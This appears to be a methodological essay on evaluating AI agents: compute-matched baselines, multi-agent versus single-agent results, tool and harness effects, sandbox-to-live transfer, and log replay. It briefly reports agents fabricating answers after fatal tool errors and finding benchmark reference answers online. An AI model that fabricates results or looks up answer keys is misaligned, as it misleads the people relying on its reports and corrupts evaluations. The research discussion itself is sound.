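In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about comparing agents that use unequal amounts of computation. They re-examined three agents with high reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three run the code they write against example tests. When the code fails, LDB debugs it, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a reflection on what went wrong before trying again.

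The researchers compared the agents with much simpler baselines. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, if the code fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so the attempts differ more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. They ran every agent and baseline five times.

Warming was not significantly less accurate than the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The original papers credited debugging and reflection for the gains without testing whether trying again would do as well.

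The baselines are fair because they see the same example tests as the agents. Those tests also make retrying unusually effective, since a failed test signals that the program should try again. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that debugging and reflection might still help on harder problems, such as those in SWE-bench, even though HumanEval could not show a benefit.

### Teams of agents at equal budgets

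The same problem returned with multi-agent systems, in which several model calls play different roles and exchange messages. A debate among five agents uses at least five times as many calls as a single answer. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several independent answers from one model.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the gain of such a team into two parts:

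p(team) − p(single) = [p(vote) − p(single)] + [p(team) − p(vote)]

The first bracket is the benefit of more samples and the second is what the discussion adds. In one of the studies he re-examined, single answers averaged 67.0% over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a vote among five answers averaged 74.7%. Using the unrounded scores, the split is

4.5 = 7.6 − 3.1

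The vote simply counted the answers that the five agents gave before they started debating. Stopping there would have been cheaper and more accurate.

Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared against the stronger baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads were clearly larger than chance against the single answer, so many were already doubtful. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the proportion is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

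Budgets rarely match exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a useful rule for unequal ones. A baseline that uses no more than the team and does at least as well is enough to reject the team's claimed advantage. To support the claim, the team has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much. If K agents debate for T rounds and read only each other's latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

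k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

single answers, where r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 23, so a vote among five answers would be far too small to prove that the debate helps. In his own test with a small Llama model, the debate cost as much as about 22 answers. It scored 56.7% on 250 exam questions, against an estimated 58.1% for voting at the same cost. The interval for the difference, from −6.5 to +3.5 points, leaves room for a small benefit.

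Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead limited the number of tokens models could use for reasoning. Four models answered questions that require several linked facts, without using tools. The agents in each team shared a token limit equal to the single agent's. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for different workers, while in the ensemble, a judge picked one of several independent answers. The table averages results across the models and two sets of questions.

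| Reasoning budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads at budgets of 500 tokens and above, but at 10,000 tokens its lead over the debate and the ensemble is only 0.6 points. The paper's title is therefore too strong for the largest budgets, where "match" would be more accurate than "outperform".

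Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can read, and M is a message written from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing on a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly and that no other agent fetches anything new. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better. A team whose members search different sources isn't covered by the theorem at all.

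The budgets were limits that the models did not have to use up. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 tokens of reasoning as a single agent, depending on which of the two systems answered correctly, and about twice as many in the sequential team. Equal limits therefore did not produce equal use, but this difference doesn't explain the single agent's lead, since the single agent used fewer tokens.

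### When the design does seem to help

Some teams of agents do better than their resources would suggest, but automatically designed teams usually don't. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design their own teams with a vote among five answers. The automatic designs usually did no better than the vote, at up to ten times the cost. Half of the 14 final designs from one system, AFlow, ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as the baseline. According to the abstract, such systems "consistently underperform" the vote, but the results include exceptions, such as the hardest mathematics questions with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

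The researchers then built a team by hand for a set of invented finance problems, in which the agent has to find prices in long tables and work out which investor reached a target. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with voting and 96.5% with the team, at a similar cost. However, ordinary Python code coordinates the team and makes the final comparison between investors, and the voting baseline had no such program. A single agent with the same code might have done nearly as well, so the 39.5-point gain combines the effects of dividing the labour and adding a new tool.

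Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and maximum number of iterations, in 260 configurations. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and every kind of team scored lower, from 17.0% to 34.6%. Agents could research different sources in parallel on the financial tasks, whereas each step of a Minecraft recipe depends on the one before. An average over both would have hidden two large effects of opposite sign. The matching did not equalise the overhead of messages between agents, which the paper puts at 58% to 515% of the single-agent baseline, depending on the type of team.

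*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models can outperform much larger single models, even when the larger models can use the tools directly. The coordinating model's ability mattered more than its helpers'. This comparison helps someone choose between a small team and a large model. To attribute the gain to teamwork, a researcher would also have to run the small coordinating model alone with the same tools and the team's total budget.

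### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) reported accuracy and cost together for 21,730 episodes, running nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in total. For each benchmark, they plotted the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent, or random mix of agents, beats on both cost and accuracy. The most expensive model tested was on this frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks.

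The higher reasoning setting failed to improve accuracy over the lower one in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that the researchers tested. The abstract's description of higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong, because the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, a count of 21 or more would still come up about one time in five. The result is good evidence that extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but only weak evidence of harm. The settings also aren't comparable across companies. "High" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish its figure.

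One of the leaderboard's most striking comparisons also mixes two causes. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two points. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the harness, but the model changed too. We can't assign the ninefold difference in cost to either one without results for GPT-5 in Browser-Use and Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct.

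A comparison that holds the model fixed is more informative. With the same model, harnesses built for one benchmark beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 cases. Part of the specialised harnesses' advantage may come from using more computation, and a fair test would spend the difference on more attempts with the general-purpose harness.

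### Scores with and without tools

Companies often publish two scores for a new model, one with tools and one without. Other things usually change between the two tests, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the value of the tools alone. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on an exam of 2,500 difficult questions.

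| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Web search, page reading, code execution, calling tools from code |
| Context handling | Reasoning only | The harness condenses the conversation every 50,000 tokens, up to 3 million in total |
| Protection against leaked answers | – | Blocked websites, and a model that reviews every transcript |
| Confirmed cases of finding the answer | – | Marked wrong |

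The 7.9 points are the net effect of all these differences. Code execution might account for most of the gain on calculations and web search for most of it on obscure facts, but we can't tell from two scores alone. The extra room to work could also help by itself. The protections are sensible, because the log analysis for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard identified eight cases on another benchmark in which agents had found the reference answer online. But they may also slightly lower the score with tools by blocking pages that contain useful information.

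Comparing a score earned with tools to one earned without them can make an improvement look like a decline. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*, citing Anthropic's table, reports that the later model, Fable 5, scored 59.0% on the same exam without tools. That is 2.2 points above Mythos Preview's score without tools and 5.7 points below its score with them. A chart of each model's best published score could easily mix the two conditions.

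Changing a model's set-up can affect its score by far more than the gap between models. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real documents, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 29.8% for Fable 5 and 24.9% for GPT-5.5, the previous best. Fable 5's score rises to 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools, a total gain of 57.8 points, compared with its 4.9-point lead over GPT-5.5. If the Python run also used the harness, the harness added 42.9 points and Python another 14.9, but this split depends on adding the harness first. Testing Python without the harness might give quite a different split. GPT-5.5 might also gain as much from the same set-up, or more.

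A single headline score can depend on a lot of computation. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting first of 74 models on its index, with a score of 65. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model wrote 275 million tokens to reach that score, compared with a median of 72.8 million, and each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Scores for the same model at lower settings would show how much of its lead remains when it writes less.

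### Reasons to leave a gain whole

Some gains can't be usefully divided between the changes that produced them. An invoice agent limited to one model call gets no benefit from `read_disputes` because it can never read the result, and extra calls don't help an agent that has nothing to look up. Since neither change helps alone, there is little point in asking which one deserves the credit. The 11-point interaction in the invented example comes from tools and budget together, and the Shapley value obscures this by splitting it equally between them.

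Customers buy whole systems. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish evaluation for researchers, who want to know why one system is better, from evaluation for developers, who have to choose one. Developers care about price and accuracy, and giving each system the same amount of computation would remove a difference they pay for. A firm that processes invoices has no reason to care whether a product's accuracy comes from clever planning or from five attempts at every invoice. It should still ask how well a cheap baseline with retries performs, because that may be the better purchase.

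Equal budgets can also handicap agents designed for long work. Kim and colleagues argue that splitting a fixed budget among several agents leaves each with too little for complicated tool use. Tran and Kiela's results lend this some support. Their ensemble trails the single agent by 8.5 points when the workers share 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.6 when they share 10,000. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 says the model's lead over the company's other models grows as tasks become longer and more complex. A test with short tasks and a tight limit would miss most of that lead. This is a good reason to give both agents the budget the new one was designed for, and preferably to compare them at a smaller budget too.

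Researchers can also match agents by tokens, dollars or time, and no single choice is always correct. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers count tokens, but in only one when they count dollars. Prices also change. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. Matching by time has a similar problem because speeds change between models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models write up to 30% faster than their predecessors, so an equal number of minutes can give them 30% more text. Tokens are usually the steadiest measure for scientifically comparing two designs that use the same model, and dollars are better for deciding what to buy.

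These objections mostly concern which question to ask. The common comparisons answer different ones:

| What differs between the two runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Everything: model, design, tools and budget | Which product works better, and at what price? |
| Only the tools | Do the tools help at this budget? |
| Only the budget | Does more computation help this agent? |
| Only the model | Which model works better in this harness? |
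| Only the design, with the budget at least matched | Does the design add anything beyond its resources? |

### The smallest table of runs

Suppose the laboratory from the start of the section adds a planner to its agent. The planner drafts a list of steps, checks each result and revises the list. The laboratory reports a score of 61%, up from 30% for the original agent, and attributes the gain to the planner. But the earlier version with tools scored 55% using 200,000 tokens per task, and the new agent uses 300,000.

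Three configurations are enough to test the claim, with the same model and tasks throughout:

| Design | Tools | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | None | 20,000 | 30% |
| Plain loop | Same as the planner's | 300,000 | 59% |
| Planner | Yes | 300,000 | 61% |

Of the 31-point gain, 29 points come from tools and tokens, and the planner adds 2. If the laboratory had used the 55% version as its control, it would have credited the planner with 6 points, 4 of which the plain loop can gain by using more tokens. The first row is needed only to explain the headline gain, and the other two are enough to show whether the planner helps at these resources. A fourth run, with the planner but no tools and only 20,000 tokens, would show whether the planner also helps when resources are scarce. It may well hurt performance there, because planning uses tokens.

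The plain loop has to use its full 300,000 tokens. If it normally finishes after 200,000, raising the limit changes nothing, and the laboratory should use the rest on further attempts. The laboratory then needs a rule for choosing one attempt. For the invoice task, a majority vote between "escalate" and "hold" will do. If the agent changes a database, the laboratory needs a program or a model to select which attempt's copy to keep. Any check the planner can use, such as example tests, must also be available for this choice, but the hidden grader must not be. If the laboratory can't match the token counts exactly, it should give the plain loop more.

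The last two rows each need about nine reruns to detect a 2-point difference on 500 tasks, by Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate. The laboratory should also report results for easy and hard tasks separately, since a planner that helps only with long tasks could well show a small average gain.

A reported gain can also come from trying many designs and keeping the best one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage, and a procedure that did not account for the search still certified a gain 24.6% of the time. The precautions for tuning prompts therefore apply to planners as well. The final comparison should use tasks kept separate from tuning, and the plain loop should get some tuning too.

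## Whether offline results carry over to live use

An agent that passes its tests in a sandbox then has to work with live services, where records change and tools fail. It may do worse there, but that alone doesn't spoil a comparison between agents. If d(A) is the number of points that agent A loses in moving from the sandbox to live use, then

live(A) − live(B) = [offline(A) − offline(B)] − [d(A) − d(B)]

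If two agents' scores drop by the same amount in live use, the gap between them stays the same. But if agent A leads agent B by 10 points offline and its score drops 15 points more than B's, B leads by 5 points in live use.

A frozen environment leaves out changing data, outages, changes to tool specifications, other people working on the same records, and tools that nobody listed in advance. Freezing the environment sometimes affects models' scores very unequally. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same tasks live and from snapshots, the gap between two models changed by more than 25 points on both benchmarks.

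### Changing data and unlisted tools

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured how much live services drift. Their benchmark records successful runs on live servers and replays the responses to the agents under test. When they repeated 246 of the recorded runs on the live servers, only 33% of the 938 completed calls returned the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. Results matched 90% of the time for developer tools but only 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources, so some snapshots go out of date much faster than others. These figures don't show whether the drift hurts some agents more than others, since an agent that reads the current value each time may be unaffected.

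The same researchers tested what happens when an agent has to find its tools. They gave four models 150 tasks, first with about eight tools that included all the necessary ones, then with tools that a search program picked from a catalogue of 1,168.

| Tools offered | Haiku | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, including all the necessary ones | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 16.7 |
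| 4 found by search | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 6.0 |
| 8 found by search | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 9.3 |
| 32 found by search | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 11.3 |

With eight tools, the search found every necessary tool for only 48% of the tasks. When a necessary tool was missing, the models succeeded in one of 1,905 attempts. A limit like this lowers the best model's score most, which narrows the differences between models. Kimi and MiniMax swap ranks in two rows, but that could be chance, since each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. All four models used the same search program, so products that each use their own could well rank differently.

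### Failing and misleading tools

*AgentRobustBench* tests how agents handle outages and confusing tools by adding these problems to 199 short tasks from existing benchmarks. Its 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a reported software bug or a published study, produce 3,522 disturbed tasks. The table shows how many points 21 models lost on these compared with the undisturbed tasks.

| Disturbance | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
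|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewording | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| An extra tool with the same name or a similar function | −1.0 | 20.0 |
| Misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost or speed | 31.8 | 50.9 |
| An error in response to the first call | 17.4 | 57.7 |

Typing errors lower every model's score by about the same amount, so a sandbox can leave them out without much harm to a comparison. Failing tools affect some models more than others, so leaving them out can change the ranking. LoopTool-32B had the highest score on the undisturbed tasks (77.9%) but came fourth on the disturbed ones (50.8%), while MUA-RL-32B rose from eighth (68.3%) to second (52.7%). Across all 21 models, the two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.81. Some of the movement is probably noise, and the paper's margins for the disturbed scores are too narrow because they are calculated as if many versions of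 one task were separate tasks.

A reversal under stress needn't mean a reversal in live use, because in this test the first call always fails. Suppose it fails in a share f of live tasks and nothing else goes wrong. The expected scores are then

LoopTool-32B: 77.9 − 39.6f

MUA-RL-32B: 68.3 − 21.8f

and they are equal at f = 9.6 / 17.8, or 54%. LoopTool-32B keeps its lead unless more than half of all first calls fail, which would be a very bad service. To predict a live ranking, a researcher needs to know how often each fault occurs, and an injected fault can't supply that number.

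*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, which uses longer tasks, typically with four tools. Each of its 1,106 tasks contains a fault that the agent can get around, such as a renamed field, a timeout, or two sources that disagree. The best of 12 models solved 51.3% of the tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher when the tools worked.

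Tian and colleagues then had these five models retry the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised their scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The agents could mostly recover once they knew what had happened.

The ranking of models changes with the kind of fault. GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points when tools crash or time out, but loses by 12.8 when a tool no longer matches its documentation. The researchers assigned each kind of fault to tasks that suited it, so this change may partly reflect differences between the tasks. Each model's score on the same tasks without faults would be needed to separate the two effects. Tian and colleagues also describe the rankings as relatively stable across types of task, but their own results don't support this. Gemini-3.1-Flash ranks second of 12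 when the calls can run in parallel and tenth when they have to run in sequence.

### Disturbance that repeats exactly

A sandbox can include problems such as tool failures and still be repeatable. In *ComplexMCP*, seeds determine both the tool failures and the starting records. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, solved 55.3% of the 47 tasks, while three volunteers with the same tools and instructions averaged 93.6%.

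The paper attributes part of the gap to agents that give up after an error they could have recovered from, citing GPT-5.1 as a prominent example. But GPT-5.1 solved 19.1% of the tasks and averaged only 0.3 failed calls per task, so more than half of the tasks it failed must have involved no failed call. The main results also include no run with the tool failures switched off, so they don't show how much those failures lowered any model's score.

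Two agents given the same random seed may not face the same faults. If the software draws a random number at every call, one extra lookup shifts all the later draws. Written fault plans, which Sigdel and Baral use in ToolMisuseBench, could avoid this. For an invoice task, a plan could specify that the first call to `read_disputes` times out, no matter when the agent makes it.

The effect of leaving out other users is the hardest to judge. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes one other person, a customer played by a language model. ComplexMCP comes closer to a shared system because its carts already contain items from an earlier session. Agents often add the new items and check out without looking at the cart, so they buy too much. In live use, a colleague could also open a dispute after the invoice agent has read the disputes but before it sets the status. Agents that check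 again before making a change would presumably cope better, so I expect performance to drop more for some agents than for others, though none of these tests measures that difference.

### What agents learn from a fixed sandbox

Training can widen the gap between a sandbox and live use. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B in a sandbox of simple location and calculation tasks, one by imitating correct episodes and the other by reinforcement learning. Both approached perfect scores there. The researchers then changed the sandbox, and the first three rows of the table show the resulting change in accuracy, in points, from the original sandbox.

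| Change | Before training | After imitation | Imitation with disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| An error message names a replacement tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Two tools work only in the opposite order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| A necessary tool breaks for good: share of correct refusals | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

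A model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose, which may explain part of the difference between the first two columns. This doesn't apply to the refusals, which imitation nearly eliminated. Reinforcement learning held up better when names were misleading or a message pointed to another tool, but it too did badly when the order of the tools changed. After a fatal error, the model trained by imitation carried on as if the call had worked. The model trained by reinforcement learning typically acknowledged the error and then made up an answer anyway.

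The improvement in the last column may not carry over to other failures, because the added training examples included redirected calls and fatal errors, much like the tests. *AgentRobustBench* has better evidence that such training transfers. Two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, one trained on ordinary examples and one on disturbed ones, scored 63.8% and 64.3% on undisturbed tasks, so a sandbox without disturbances would have shown almost no difference between them. On disturbed tasks, they scored 40.4% and 46.3%. The second version also lost less when the first call failed (23.1 points instead of 31.5), although its training had included no such failures.

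Anyone can train on a public sandbox, so a high score may reflect practice with its particular tools and rules, even if the model has never seen the answers. New seeds only partly solve this, because in ComplexMCP they replace the people and prices but leave the tools and the 47 instructions the same. Renaming tools or changing a rule, as Lv and colleagues did, is a better way to check whether a model is relying on learned routines.

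Private tasks stay out of training data for longer, but outsiders can't inspect the grader, and testing a hosted model means sending the tasks to the company that serves it. Another option is to generate new tasks for each comparison. Kamiński and colleagues' software does this by having language models write tasks from whatever servers a researcher supplies. This can favour models from the same family as the one that wrote the tasks. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks written by its own family and 46.4% of the rest. GPT-5.4-mini had an even larger advantage on its own family's tasks, but some models did much worse on theirs. The average advantage was only 0.5 points, so the large gaps for individual models may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. Leaving out each model's own-family tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third and barely changed the ranking otherwise. A new batch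 may also be easier or harder than the last, so every model in a comparison has to run on the same batch.

### Why a log can't replace an environment

A log of one agent's run may not be enough to judge another agent, though reusing it would avoid an expensive live run. Suppose the log shows an agent reading invoice 1047, its payments and its disputes. If a second agent asks for the customer record instead, the log has no reply to that request, and all of the first agent's later actions followed from replies the second agent never saw.

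In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured this problem for routers, programs that choose which model handles each step. Researchers often evaluate routers by combining logged outputs from different models. Gonuguntla instead ran an agent on SWE-bench Verified tasks, then recreated the point 30% or 70% of the way through each run by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container. Either the same model or a different one continued from there. The table shows how much of the rest of the original run the new run matched before the first command that differed.

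| Original model and switching point | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, at 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, at 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, at 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, at 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

The first column matters because even the same model deviates from its log. The second shows that after an early switch, at least 92% of the log doesn't match the actual run. This measure is strict, since it counts two differently worded commands as different even when they do the same thing.

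Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's own logged run. The predictions matched the real outcomes at least 96% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five. Solve rates were only 0% to 3%, so there is too little evidence to show that logs rank routers in the wrong order. The finding that the runs diverge quickly rests on much more data.

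Replaying a fixed log can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves this for a simple learner that chooses twice between two options. A bad first result may lead the learner to the better option. Removing that result from the log seems to help, even though the learner would have done worse if it had never happened. The theorem concerns training, but early events also change what comes later in tool use.

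A resettable environment can compute a reply to any supported request from its current state, while a log contains replies only to the requests that someone made. Stored responses fall between the two. In Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark, a call without a recorded counterpart returns an error, so an agent that uses a valid new method fails. Human reviewers of one model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 that the software failed. Some of those 230 may have failed because of other strict rules, such as rejecting equivalent tools that were not listed.

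The reset has to restore everything that matters. Gonuguntla checked this by comparing the commands' return codes, which matched in 99.99% of 11,702 cases, but matching codes don't guarantee matching states. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of AppWorld, points to hidden state that ordinary checks can miss and notes earlier work on random number generators that resume from the wrong place. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes software with a stricter check, which rejects a restored state unless the fingerprints of the relevant files, services and sessions match.

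Logs are still adequate for studying the run they record. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) applies a fixed grader to stored messages and tool calls without running the model again, which reproduces the score exactly. Researchers can score old episodes with a new grader in the same way.

### Causes and forecasts

Defenders of controlled tests reply that the tests are meant to find causes, not to forecast live results. For many purposes, finding causes is enough. If raising the completion cap stops replies from being cut off in the sandbox, a developer who finds cut-off replies in the product's logs has a good reason to raise it, whatever the live success rate turns out to be. The same applies to fixing a parser that hides tool calls. In both cases, the developer can check whether the product has the same problem as the sandbox.

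The reply is too weak when someone uses the score to choose an agent or to estimate how many invoices it will handle correctly, because these forecasts need evidence about d(A) and d(B). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, warns that benchmark results may not predict usefulness because of harness limits and recurring failures, and recommends systematic log analysis. A developer can also repeat the comparison with the live service's known faults added at realistic rates. If the better agent stays ahead, its lead is more likely to carry over to live use.

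Random assignment can also settle causal questions in live use. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomly decided at each eligible tool call whether to review it or run it directly, then compared the final outcomes. Reviews helped with several kinds of order handling in τ-bench's retail tasks, while in ToolSandbox the effect varied with the agent and the skill. These were sandbox experiments, but the method needs only the recorded history, the random assignments and the outcomes, which a live system can provide. A firm choosing between two invoice agents could assign each new invoice to one of them at random and have a clerk approve every decision before anything goes to the debt collector.
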